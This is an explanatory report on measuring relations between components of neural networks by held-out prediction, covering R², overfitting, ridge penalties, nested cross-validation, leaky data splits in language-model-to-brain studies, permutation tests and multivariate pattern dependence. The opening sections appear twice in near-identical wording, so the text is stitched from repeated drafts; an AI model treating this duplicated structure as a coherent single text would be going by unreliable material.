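# Measuring information flow between modules of neural networks by held-out prediction

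## What it means to predict one part of a network from another

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small numerical parts, and researchers often want to know whether two parts of a trained network are related. Held-out prediction is one way to test this. A researcher records the activity of both parts while the network processes a large set of inputs, fits a statistical model that predicts one part's activity from the other's, and scores the predictions on inputs that were not used for fitting. Neuroscientists developed the method to study how brain regions interact. The procedure is fairly simple, but interpreting a good score is harder.

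### Units, components and modules

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. For a given input, a unit outputs one number, its activation. Typically it multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights. Units are arranged in layers, and each unit takes its input from earlier layers, not from other units in its own layer.

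Large language models use a design called the transformer, which represents each word or word fragment in a text as a long list of numbers. Every layer adds its output to that list, and later layers take the running sum, called the residual stream, as their input. Besides ordinary units, a transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. A head's output is also a list of numbers, so a researcher can record it in the same way.

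In this report, a component is any part of a network whose activity a researcher chooses to record, such as a layer, an attention head, a group of neurons, or the residual stream at some depth. A module is a set of units or directions that interact more with one another than with the rest of the network. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of units, and directions matter because networks often store a quantity across many units at once. A partition divides the whole network into proposed modules.

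Researchers do not agree on how to define a module precisely. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, describe defining and quantifying modularity as an open problem. They look for modules among units that function similarly, so they must decide how to measure that similarity. Others use the weights, and look for groups of units with strong connections inside and weak connections between them. The two approaches can give different partitions, so a component picked out by hand may be a module, part of one, or parts of several. Prediction works on any of these, but finding the boundaries is a separate problem.

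### The procedure

The source is the component whose activations the predictor takes as input, and the target is the component whose activations it predicts. These terms don't imply a causal direction, so a researcher can predict an early layer from a late one even though signals in most networks run only from early to late.

Suppose the source has 300 units and the target 200. The test then goes as follows.

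1. Run the network on many inputs and record both components. This gives two tables with one row per input, the first with 300 columns and the second with 200.
2. Split the inputs into a fitting set and a held-out set, for instance four fifths and one fifth.
3. Fit a predictor on the fitting set. The simplest is linear: it guesses each target unit's activation as a weighted sum of the 300 source activations plus a constant.
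4. Give the predictor the source activations from the held-out set, and compare its guesses with what the target actually did.

The split is needed because the linear predictor in this example has 200 × 301 = 60,200 adjustable numbers, enough to fit chance patterns in the training data (overfitting), which only fresh data will reveal.

The usual score is R². Write yᵢ for the target's activations on held-out input i, ŷᵢ for the predictor's guess, and ȳ for the target's average activations over the held-out set. Then

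R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²

where ‖·‖² means "square every entry and add them up". The top of the fraction is the predictor's total squared error. The bottom is the error of someone who ignores the source and guesses the average every time. Held-out R² is thus the share of the target's variance that the predictor explains on new data. A perfect predictor scores 1.

Suppose the target is a single unit whose activations on four held-out inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 6. Guessing the average, 3, every time gives a total squared error of 4 + 1 + 0 + 9 = 14. A predictor that guesses 2, 2, 3 and 5 has a squared error of 2, so its R² is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. One that guesses 6, 3, 2 and 1 has a squared error of 52 and an R² of about −2.7. A negative R² means that the predictor did worse than guessing the average.

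R² is based on squared error, so a moderate score makes a prediction look more accurate than it is. At an R² of 0.4, the squared error has dropped by 40%, but its square root, the typical error, has dropped by only about 23%.

When the target has many units, the formula above pools them, so units with large variance have the most influence on R². Suppose a target has two units with variances 99 and 1, and the predictor gets the first exactly right but does no better on the second than predicting its mean. The pooled R² is 0.99, but the average of the two units' separate R² values is 0.5. Researchers use both conventions, and a reader who doesn't know which one was used can be badly misled.

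The score can also change when the source and target are swapped. For example, suppose component A has two unrelated units of equal variance, and component B is a copy of one of them. A then predicts B perfectly, but B predicts only half the variance of A. A score therefore applies only to a particular source, target, set of inputs and kind of predictor, and may change if any of these changes.

### Why neuroscientists needed this, and why others might

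Neuroscientists can record activity in several brain regions with a scanner or electrodes, but they seldom have a diagram of which cells send signals to which. To study whether two regions interact, they must therefore rely mostly on the recorded activity, and a natural approach is to measure how well one region's activity predicts the other's.

None of this seems to apply to an artificial network, because every weight is stored in a file. According to *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024), the two fields differ mainly in that brains are opaque, whereas artificial networks are far more accessible. If one can look up the connections, there seems to be little reason to estimate a relation from activity.

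Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the tiny nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. As He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out, the map alone was not enough to describe how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. Vilas and colleagues describe a similar disappointment with the large projects to map the human brain's connections, which one critic said had "overpromised and underdelivered". One reason they give is that a circuit rarely corresponds one-to-one to a function.

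I would not lean on the comparison too hard.

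## What it means to predict one part of a network from another

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small numerical parts, and people who study trained networks often want to know whether two of those parts are related. Held-out prediction is one way to test this. A researcher records the activity of both parts while the network processes a large set of inputs, fits a statistical model that predicts one part's activity from the other's, and scores the predictions on inputs not used in the fitting. Neuroscientists developed such methods to study how brain regions interact. The procedure is fairly simple, but it is harder to say what a good score proves.

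### Units, components and modules

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. For a given input, a unit outputs one number, its activation. Typically it multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights. Units are arranged in layers, and the units in a layer work in parallel, taking input from earlier layers but not from each other.

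Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into words or fragments of words and assigns each one a long list of numbers. Each layer adds its output to that list, and later layers take the running sum, called the residual stream, as their input. Besides ordinary units, a transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. A head's output is also a list of numbers, so researchers can record it in the same way.

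A component is any part of a network whose activity a researcher chooses to record, such as a layer, an attention head, a group of neurons, or the residual stream at some depth. A module is a set of units or directions that interact more with one another than with the rest of the network. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of units, and directions matter because networks often store a quantity across many units. A partition divides a network's units or directions into proposed modules.

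Researchers do not agree on how to define a module precisely. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, describe defining and quantifying modularity as an open problem. They look for modules among units that function similarly, so they must decide what counts as similar function. Others use the weights to look for groups of units with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups. The two approaches can divide the same network differently. A component that someone picks out by hand may therefore be a module, part of one, or parts of several. Prediction can be used on any of these, but finding the module boundaries is a separate problem.

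### The procedure

The source is the component whose activations go into the predictor, and the target is the component whose activations it predicts. These terms do not imply a causal direction. A researcher can predict an early layer from a late one, even though signals in most networks run only from early to late.

Suppose the source has 300 units and the target 200. The test then goes as follows.

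1. Run the network on many inputs and record both components. This gives two tables with one row per input, the source's with 300 columns and the target's with 200.
2. Split the inputs into a fitting set and a held-out set, for instance four fifths and one fifth.
3. Fit a predictor on the fitting set. The simplest is linear: it guesses each target unit's activation as a weighted sum of the 300 source activations plus a constant.
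4. Give the predictor the source activations from the held-out set, and compare its guesses with what the target actually did.

The linear predictor in this example has 200 × 301 = 60,200 adjustable numbers, enough to fit chance patterns in the data. The split is needed because this overfitting shows up only on fresh data.

The usual score is R². Write yᵢ for the target's activations on held-out input i, ŷᵢ for the predictor's guess, and ȳ for the target's average activations over the held-out set. Then

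R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²

where ‖·‖² means "square every entry and add them up". The top of the fraction is the predictor's total squared error. The bottom is the error of someone who ignores the source and guesses the average every time. Held-out R² is thus the share of the target's variance that the predictor explains on new data. A perfect predictor scores 1.

Suppose the target is a single unit whose activations on four held-out inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 6. Guessing the average, 3, every time gives a total squared error of 4 + 1 + 0 + 9 = 14. A predictor that guesses 2, 2, 3 and 5 has a squared error of 2, so its R² is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. One that guesses 6, 3, 2 and 1 has a squared error of 52 and an R² of about −2.7. A negative R² means that the predictor did worse than guessing the average.

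R² measures the reduction in squared error, which makes middling predictions look better than they are. At an R² of 0.4, the squared error has dropped by 40%, but its square root, the typical error, has dropped by only about 23%.

When the target has many units, the formula above pools them, so units with large variance dominate the score. Suppose a target has two units with variances 99 and 1, and the predictor gets the first exactly right but does no better than the mean on the second. The pooled R² is 0.99, but the average of the two units' separate R² values is 0.5. Researchers use both conventions, and a reader who does not know which one produced a number can badly misinterpret it.

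Swapping the source and target can also change the score. Suppose component A has two independent units of equal variance, and component B is a copy of one of them. Then A predicts B perfectly, but B predicts only half of A's variance. So a score applies only to a particular source, target, set of inputs and kind of predictor, and may change if any of these does.

### Why read activity when the weights are on file

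Neuroscientists can record activity in several brain regions with a scanner or electrodes, but they seldom have a diagram of which cells send signals to which. The recorded activity is therefore most of the evidence they have about whether two regions interact, and a natural way to use it is to test how well one region's activity predicts the other's.

None of this seems to apply to an artificial network, where every weight is in a file and one can look up the connections instead of estimating a relation from activity. According to *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024), the main difference between neuroscience and AI interpretability is that brains are opaque and artificial networks are far more accessible.

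Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the tiny nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that the map alone was not enough to describe how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. Vilas and colleagues describe similar disappointment with efforts to map the human brain's connections, which one critic said had "overpromised and underdelivered". They say one reason is that a piece of circuitry rarely corresponds one-to-one to a function.

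The worm's wiring map leaves out much of what each connection does, whereas an artificial network's weights and architecture fix its output exactly, and anyone with the file can rerun it as often as they like. But nobody can learn how the network works simply by reading its weights. In *Interpretability*, a call for research proposals posted by Bergal and Beckstead (2021), Chris Olah compared the weights to the assembly instructions of a complex computer program. The largest reverse-engineered circuit he could point to at that time had about 50,000 parameters. By 2024, frontier systems had hundreds of billions (He et al., 2024).

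Activations also show what happens on real inputs, which is hard to get from the weights alone. A large weight has no effect if the unit it leads out of stays at zero on every actual text. Two components with no direct connection may still vary together, either through a chain of layers between them or because both depend on the same feature of the input.

Olah suggested that research on modularity might divide networks into parts, only some of which would need auditing for safety, so that researchers wouldn't have to understand the whole network. As a hypothetical example of success, he described a group of neurons that handles social reasoning and makes up 0.1% of the model. Such a division helps only if the parts are fairly separate. Predicting one part from another seems like a way to check this, and someone soon proposed roughly that.

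### Half of layer 7

In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, responded to Olah's text with *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Christiano set a demanding standard, that someone who understands a piece of a network should be able to replace it without making the network worse. His example was a set of neurons that detect curves in images. Setting their activations to zero lowered the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with a hand-written curve detector recovered half of the lost accuracy.

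A commenter on the post proposed the much easier approach of testing whether machine learning can predict the activations in one set of neurons from those in another. The commenter expected the prediction errors to give straightforward estimates of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

The respondent accepted the experiment but asked about its use. Suppose that, on some collection of texts, half of layer 7 explains 40% of the variance in the other half, and that this rises slowly towards perhaps 55% as the predictor gets bigger. The respondent asked "What's the upshot of models being that predictable rather than more or less" and what one would do with the predictor. They saw more promise in such techniques as part of a focused project to understand what models are thinking, and were unsure what to make of them in isolation.

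The commenter's answer was that if two halves of a network have little mutual information, a researcher can understand one without first understanding the other. The commenter therefore proposed grouping neurons into a hierarchy by such measurements, and even training a network to be modular, which is possible because the measurement is differentiable and training can optimize it directly. This is a decent answer for scores near zero, but it does little to explain a score of 40%, and real scores will often be in that middle range. The reply's question is still the right one to ask about every score the method produces.

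The 40% is hard to interpret partly because people may take a score to support any of three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the two halves share information, meaning that knowing the activations of one reduces uncertainty about the other. A held-out R² of 0.4 on a large sample is good evidence for this, at least on texts like the ones in the test. But in the reply's scenario, with the same two halves, the predictor explains 40% or nearly 55% of the variance depending on its size, so neither figure is simply the amount of information they share.

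A stronger claim is that two components share a representation, meaning that both encode the same features of the input and a simple transformation relates their encodings. Components can have information in common without sharing a representation. Suppose one group of neurons responds to legal language and another to long sentences. Legal documents usually have long sentences, so on a collection with many contracts each group will predict the other reasonably well, even though they represent different things. On a collection of long-winded novels and tersely drafted contracts, the prediction would fail, or the correlation would even become negative.

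The strongest interpretation is that one component sends signals to the other, so that changing the activity of the source would change the target. The architecture rules this out for the two halves of layer 7, because units in the same layer work in parallel and neither half receives anything from the other. The 40% must therefore come from a common cause, the earlier layers that feed both halves.

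A score near zero also doesn't show that two components are unconnected. Suppose an early component is active only on French text and has strong connections to a later one. On English text, the early component stays constant, so it can't predict how the later one varies, and the score is about zero despite the connection.

To find out whether a signal passes, a researcher has to intervene by setting the source's activity to a chosen value and watching the target. Even when researchers can intervene, knowing where information sits can be a poor guide to what a change will do. Vilas and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues on how a GPT model recalls facts, which found that locating the layers that carry a fact did not ensure that intervening on them would edit it successfully.

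## Why the prediction is scored on data not used to fit it

Suppose a source of 500 units and a target of one unit output random numbers independently of each other. A researcher records 1,000 inputs and fits a predictor by least squares, which means choosing the weights that minimize the squared error on those inputs. The predictor will score an R² of about 0.5 on these 1,000 inputs and about −1 on new ones.

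### Fitting noise

Write n for the number of fitting inputs and p for the number of source units. If source and target are unrelated, then on average

R² on the fitting data ≈ p/n

R² on new data ≈ −p/(n − p − 1)

The first formula comes from geometry. The target's activations on 1,000 inputs are a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. The predictions that 500 weights can produce form a flat 500-dimensional slice of that space, and least squares picks the point in the slice nearest the target. The projection of a random point onto such a slice has, on average, half the point's squared length, so the predictor explains half the variance. When p equals n, the slice fills the whole space and the fit is perfect, whatever the data. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives typical values of 1, 0.5 and 0.05 for p = n, n/2 and n/20. These scores vary little from sample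 to sample. Under the exact distribution in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), which assumes normally distributed noise, two unrelated components of this size nearly always get a fitted R² between 0.45 and 0.55.

The fitted weights partly match noise in the training data, and that noise doesn't recur on new inputs. The predictor's guesses therefore vary without tracking the target, and in this example they vary about as much as the target does. The squared error is then the target's variance plus the guesses' variance, which is about twice the error from always guessing the average, so the score is about 1 − 2 = −1. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) contains a short proof of the general result, assuming independent inputs, normally distributed source activations, noise of constant size, and n greater than p + 1.

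Adding target units changes neither formula, because each target unit has its own weights. The 60,200-number predictor in the previous section is 200 separate regressions with 301 numbers each, so the relevant comparison is between 301 and the number of inputs.

Overfitting also hides real relations. Suppose that the best possible weights, which one could find only with unlimited data, would explain a share ρ² of the target's variance. Least squares then scores about ρ² − (1 − ρ²) × p/(n − p − 1) on new data. For a source of 500 units this gives:

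| Fitting inputs | Unrelated: fitting data | Unrelated: new data | True share 0.5: new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.83 | −5.05 | −2.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | −0.005 | 0.50 |

With 1,000 inputs, a source that could explain half of the target's variance scores zero.

Real activations don't follow the distribution the formulas assume. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, makes no assumption about how the source's values are distributed, and finds that overfitting causes a larger loss of accuracy when a few observations lie far from the rest, because those few strongly influence the fit. In simulations with 10 predictors and 100 observations, skewed predictors made this loss about a third larger. In a published study that predicted personality from smartphone use, the loss was more than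 five times what it would be under the formulas' assumptions. Units that stay at zero on most text and respond strongly to a few inputs have the same kind of skew, so the table is probably optimistic.

Someone studying an artificial network can usually run more inputs to reduce overfitting. With 500 unrelated source units, keeping the error from overfitting below 0.01 takes about 50,000 inputs, which is easy on a computer but infeasible in a brain scanner. The inputs must be independent, though, and it is easy to break that condition without noticing.

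### Ridge penalties and the inner split

When more data is not available, the usual remedy is ridge regression, which chooses weights to minimise the squared error plus a penalty, κ times the sum of the squared weights. Setting κ to zero gives least squares, and a very large κ pushes all the weights towards zero, so the predictor always outputs the target's average. Intermediate values shrink the weights most along directions in which the source varies little, where the data constrain them least. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced rank regression for neural communication*, consider such a penalty especially important when there are few samples relative to the number of recorded neurons.

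The effect can be expressed as a reduction in the number of weights. If λⱼ is the source's total squared variation along its j-th principal direction, the effective number of weights is the sum over all directions of λⱼ/(λⱼ + κ). The case above where least squares scored zero had 500 uncorrelated source units, 1,000 inputs and a true share of 0.5. If the true weights are spread evenly over the units, Tipton's formulas give a recommended κ of 500, which leaves about 293 effective weights. The expected held-out R² is then about 0.29, which is well below 0.5 but high enough to detect the relation.

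Researchers seldom know enough to calculate κ, so they choose it from the data, usually by cross-validation. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the inputs into k equal parts, or folds, fits the predictor on all but one, scores it on the remaining one, and repeats this until each input has been used once for testing and k − 1 times for fitting. In the extreme case, leave-one-out, each fold is a single input. For linear predictors, leave-one-out needs only one fit, because a formula converts each input's error under that fit into the error the predictor would have made if fitted without that input.

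There is a catch when cross-validation both chooses κ and supplies the final score. If a researcher tries twenty penalties and reports the best held-out score, the held-out data has taken part in the fitting. Fang, Poskanzer and Anzellotti (2022), in *PyMVPD*, which describes software for predicting one brain region's activity from another's, call this circular analysis and warn that it produces false positives. The solution is a second split inside the first:

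1. Set aside one outer fold for testing.
2. Divide the remaining data into inner folds, and use them to find the penalty that predicts best.
3. Refit with that penalty on all the data outside the test fold.
4. Score the result once on the test fold, then move to the next outer fold.

Each outer fold may have a different penalty. This is fine because the score is for the whole procedure, including choosing the penalty, and not for any one set of weights.

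Any other step that learns from the data should also use only the fitting data. Many analyses first compress the source to a few dozen principal components, the directions in which it varies most. The researcher should find those directions on the fitting data and apply them unchanged to the test data. Finding them on all the data is a fairly mild error, because this step doesn't use the target. Choosing source units by their correlation with the target on all the data is far worse. If someone searches 10,000 noise units for the 50 that correlate best with the target, and only then splits the data, those 50 will also predict the target on the test inputs, because the test inputs helped to choose them.

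Scores from different papers may also use slightly different baselines. The R² formula in the previous section compares the predictor with the average of the held-out data, while many neuroscientists compare it with the average of the fitting data, the only average available when the predictor is fitted. The two baselines agree for large samples but may differ when test folds contain only a few dozen inputs.

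### How a split leaks

A researcher records activations on 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) from 200 documents and sets aside a random fifth of the tokens for testing. No token is in both sets, but nearly every test token has its neighbours in the fitting set, and the test set contains no new documents. A document about tax law shifts the activations of many components in a characteristic way throughout. A predictor with enough weights can learn to recognise this particular document from the source's activations and output the target's typical activations for it. It will then do well on the held-out tokens and badly on a new document about tax law.

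Holding out whole documents keeps neighbouring tokens in the same set. Leave-one-out is about the worst choice for text, because it leaves both neighbours of every test token in the fitting set. Prompts built from the same template also need to stay together. If "The capital of France is" goes into the fitting set and "The capital of Spain is" into the test set, the test mostly measures whether the predictor remembers the template. Web text is also full of repeated licence notices and navigation menus, so a collection that contains them needs deduplicating before it is split.

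Grouping also changes the effective sample size. For any property that varies mainly between documents, 100,000 tokens from 200 documents are closer to 200 samples than to 100,000, so 200 is the better number to use when estimating overfitting.

The best evidence of how much a leaky split can distort results comes from research that uses language models to predict brain activity. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. They gave each model the text that people had read or heard, and fitted a regression from the model's activations to the people's brain responses. The best model, GPT2-XL, has about 1.5 billion parameters, and on one dataset it accounted for all the variance that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain, like the model, is built around predicting upcoming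 words.

In that dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, and there is one brain measurement per sentence. The 2021 study shuffled the sentences before splitting them into fitting and test data, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. Brain activity drifts slowly, so neighbouring measurements are alike whatever the person is reading. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, tested how much this mattered by building a predictor that contains no language. It gives each sentence its own number, blurred slightly into the numbers of neighbouring sentences in the same passage, so it encodes only which sentences were close together in time.

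With shuffled splits, this predictor beat GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments. It also accounted for about 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and about 63% in the other. When Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages instead, GPT2-XL's middle layers predicted best, whereas its early and late layers had predicted best under shuffling. The correlation between the layer scores from the two kinds of split was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other, so the leak had affected some layers' scores more than others.

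*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended this to all three datasets and 44 models. With whole passages, sentences or stories held out, GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed clearly above zero on every dataset, while the time-only predictor necessarily scored exactly zero. The main 2021 finding, that models better at predicting the next word also predict the brain better, was no longer significant among models that use context. However, neighbouring sentences are also alike in content, so some of what the time-only predictor captures is probably linguistic. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this and add that these datasets cannot separate the effects of time and linguistic content.

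Hadidi and colleagues found shuffled splits in only one of the 28 studies that used other datasets, so leaky splits are not a problem across the whole field. A reviewer of the preprint emphasized this in *Open reviews* (2025), and pointed out that studies with far more participants do find the link between next-word prediction and brain prediction. More worryingly, only one of the eight studies that Hadidi and colleagues identified as shuffling clearly reported it, so readers of the other seven could not have known.

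### Choosing the winner on the test data

Neuroscientists use the term "double dipping" for selecting a result and measuring it on the same data. The penalty example is one case. Picking the best-scoring layer is another, even though it may not look like fitting. Suppose that all 48 layers of GPT2-XL predicted a target equally well, and that each measured score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 48 scores would then be about 0.045 too high on average. Real layers have correlated errors, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

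Hadidi and colleagues chose the best layer on the test data, to stay comparable with the 2021 study. They also chose among 48 settings for their simple predictors, to give both sides the same advantage, and checked that choosing on separate data gave nearly identical results. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a more recent comparison of small language models with brain recordings, avoids the problem by using a summary fixed in advance, the average score over all twelve layers. I think this is better for work on networks, where a researcher may have dozens of layers and hundreds of attention heads to pick from. The same caution applies to choosing the number of directions that a reduced-rank regression lets through, or to tuning a partition of a network into modules until the prediction scores look right.

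Averaging can also bias a score upwards if negative R² values are first set to zero, as the reviewer in *Open reviews* objected that the preprint had done. If two units score −0.3 and 0.1, their average is −0.1, but setting the negative score to zero raises it to 0.05. It also hides strongly negative scores, which are useful warnings that something in the fitting has gone wrong.

### What chance would score

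Even with a clean split, a researcher needs to know what the procedure would score if source and target were unrelated. To estimate this with a permutation test, the researcher pairs each input's source activations with the target activations from some other input, reruns the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty, and repeats this perhaps 999 times. If b of the 999 scrambled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/1,000.

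The scrambling has to preserve the grouping in the data. Shuffling individual tokens destroys the similarity between neighbours, which makes the scrambled data too easy to beat. The *Open reviews* reviewer suggests shuffling whole blocks, or rotating one of the two recordings in time so that it keeps its own slow drift but loses its alignment with the other. For a language model, one could swap whole documents of similar length.

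The scrambled scores can also be a better benchmark than zero. With 500 source units, 1,000 inputs and least squares, a source that could truly explain a quarter of the target's variance scores about −0.5. The prediction is very poor, but the score is strong evidence of a relation because it is far above the −1 that unrelated components get.

For two components of the same network, "no relation" is a weak hypothesis to reject. Both respond to the same text, so some relation nearly always exists, and with 100,000 independent inputs even an R² of 0.001 can be statistically significant. A stricter test compares the source with a control that shares its incidental properties. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, did this for eight language models and three sets of brain recordings. The controls included random features with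 the same number of dimensions, random features that drift at the same speed, time-shifted copies, and activations with the token order or layer labels scrambled. Jia held out blocks of time and fitted the penalty and the dimension reduction on training data only.

Of 11,232 raw held-out scores, 5,541 (49%) were positive, about what one would expect if the true scores were all zero, although Jia describes positive prediction as widespread. Of 432 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 67 passed the strict rule, which required beating both simple features of the stimulus and the strongest matched control. None of the 67 came from the magnetoencephalography dataset, which contains recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. Averaged over participants, the raw correlations were below 0.01 in all three datasets.

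The strict rule is also biased against the real model, because the strongest of several noisy controls will look better than it is, just as the best of 48 layers does. But if the real model were just one more control among nine or so, it would still come first about a tenth of the time by luck, compared with the 16% observed (67 of 432). I read the result as weak evidence for a small effect in some places. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), a companion analysis of the same three datasets, used stricter rules and found no case that passed, so with effects this small, the answer depends on the choice of control.

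### The noise ceiling

When a person sees the same sentence twice, the two brain recordings will differ. No predictor can anticipate the difference, so the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling, is below 1. Researchers estimate the ceiling from how well repeated recordings, or recordings from different people, predict one another, and often report a model's score as a fraction of it. For example, a raw score of 0.02 under a ceiling of 0.04 becomes 50%. When the ceiling is close to zero, small errors in estimating it cause large errors in the percentage, so Jia's June study ignored ceilings below 0.10, which removed half of its 36 reliability estimates.

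A trained artificial network is normally deterministic, so the same input gives the same activations apart from small rounding differences. Noise therefore does not limit how well the activations can be predicted. If the source contains everything that determines the target, a sufficiently flexible predictor with enough data can reach an R² of 1. The full residual stream at one layer, over all positions in the text, is such a source for any later layer, because the layers in between compute the later residual stream from it.

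So when a score in a network falls short of 1, either the source lacks some information about the target, the predictor is too simple to extract it, or there were too few inputs to fit the predictor. Fitting the predictor on 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 inputs helps show whether there were too few. If the score is still rising, it partly reflects the sample size. Fitting a larger kind of predictor helps show whether the first was too simple. There is no noise ceiling below 1 to compare scores with, so it isn't obvious whether the 40% and 55% for the two halves of layer 7 are high or low.

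### What the argument establishes

The argument for held-out scoring is roughly that if a predictor does better than chance on test inputs it had no access to, and those inputs are fresh draws from the same pool as the fitting inputs, then the source and target are related across that pool. I think this argument is sound and resolves the problem posed by the 0.5 at the start of this section. Its premises can still fail in practice if someone selects on the test data or splits a document between the fitting and test sets, but both mistakes are avoidable.

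Even if the prediction holds on held-out data, the relation between two modules may come from a common cause, or confound, because a confound present in the fitting data will be present in the test data too. Fang and colleagues make this point about brain scans, where some sources of noise affect several regions at once, so researchers have to clean the signal before fitting a model.

For example, an untrained GPT2-XL has random weights and has learned nothing about language, yet its activations predicted brain responses well enough for some researchers to credit the transformer's design with being brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues traced the effect on the passage dataset to two properties of the stimulus, the length of a sentence and its position in the passage. The random network's activations carry information about both. A function inside its first layer gives every token a positive average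 activation, so the sum over a sentence's tokens grows with the sentence's length. The activations also reflect position because the model adds a fixed vector for each place in the text. Once the regression included these two properties, the untrained model added nothing to the prediction of held-out passages.

Trained models did only somewhat better. Hadidi and colleagues measured how much the simple features and the language model overlapped by fitting three regressions, one on the simple features, one on the language model and one on both. If the simple features score 0.30, the language model 0.32 and both together 0.34, then the language model adds 0.04 to the simple features. That is an eighth of the language model's own score, so the simple features account for the other seven eighths. On the three real datasets, simple features such as position and word rate, plus fixed word vectors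 on the passage dataset, accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-XL explained.

The same three regressions can be used inside a network. Many components of a transformer vary with a token's position in the text, and any two of them will predict each other in every fold. A researcher can put position, word frequency and document length into the regression first, then measure how much adding the source improves the prediction. This only controls for confounds the researcher has thought of. It can also remove too much, because position in a sentence is correlated with real changes in meaning, and Hadidi and colleagues could not tell whether the brain responses reflected position or meaning.

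The argument also does not apply to inputs from a different pool, even with a random split of a larger collection. Testing whether the relation extends to them requires holding out a whole kind of input. The reviewer in *Open reviews* lists several versions of this from brain research, such as testing on new stories, on words that never occurred in the fitting data, or on a different person. For a language model, we could fit the predictor on news and score it on computer code. If the score collapses, the original relation was still real, but it depended on something about news.

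## Multivariate pattern dependence

*Multivariate pattern dependence* (Anzellotti, Caramazza and Saxe, 2017) proposed a method of the same name, MVPD, which predicts the whole pattern of activity in one brain region from the whole pattern in another and scores the prediction on held-out data. Functional connectivity, the standard way to study interactions between brain regions, averages the measurements in each region at every moment and correlates the two averages over time, without using held-out data.

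The measurements come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Averaging over a region's voxels can hide information. Suppose half of the voxels respond more strongly to a familiar face and the other half respond less strongly by the same amount. The average never changes, so it correlates with nothing, even though you could tell from any single voxel whether the face is familiar.

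Some earlier methods also used patterns of activity. Researchers trained a classifier for each region to recognise, for instance, an object's colour from the region's activity, then checked whether the classifiers succeeded on the same trials. This detects only relations that involve the categories the experimenter chose, whereas MVPD derives its dimensions from the data.

### From runs to a score

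An fMRI experiment consists of several runs, each an unbroken stretch of scanning. X is a table of the source's activity in every run except one, with a row for each time point and a column for each voxel, and Y is the matching table for the target. X′ and Y′ are the tables for the run left out. The method has five steps.

1. Find the principal components of X, and separately those of Y. Keep the top few of each, and store their voxel weights as the columns of two matrices, P for the source and Q for the target.
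2. Compute the reduced patterns XP and YQ, which have one column per component instead of one per voxel.
3. Use least squares to find the matrix B that brings XPB closest to YQ.
4. Predict the left-out run as X′PB, with P and B unchanged, and compare the result with what actually happened, Y′Q.
5. Repeat with each run left out in turn, and average the scores.

The reduction in step 1 guards against overfitting. With 123 voxels in each region, a direct regression would need 123 × 123 = 15,129 weights, whereas with three components on each side B has nine. Anzellotti and colleagues chose the number of components with a standard criterion that balances goodness of fit against the number of components. However, P and Q depend only on variance, so if two regions are related through a direction in which one of them varies little, step 1 discards the relation. Reduced-rank regression, the subject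 of the next section, instead selects directions by how well they predict.

The main score is a weighted correlation:

r̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ rⱼ

Here rⱼ is the correlation between column j of the prediction X′PB and column j of Y′Q, and wⱼ is meant to be the share of the target's variance along component j. The paper's formula for wⱼ divides the component's singular value by the sum of the singular values. Variance is proportional to the square of a singular value, so these weights are more even than the variance shares, and anyone implementing the method has to choose between the two. With singular values of 3 and 1, the paper's formula gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, but the variance shares are 0.9 and 0.1.

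Correlation also does not penalize predictions of the wrong size. Suppose a target unit's activations on four held-out inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the predictions are a tenth of those values. The correlation is 1, but the held-out R² is about −1.9. The software of Fang and colleagues uses a third measure, one minus the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the target, which gives 0.19 here. They describe it as sensitive to a difference in means, but taking the variance of the errors removes any constant error, so such a difference does not affect the printed formula.

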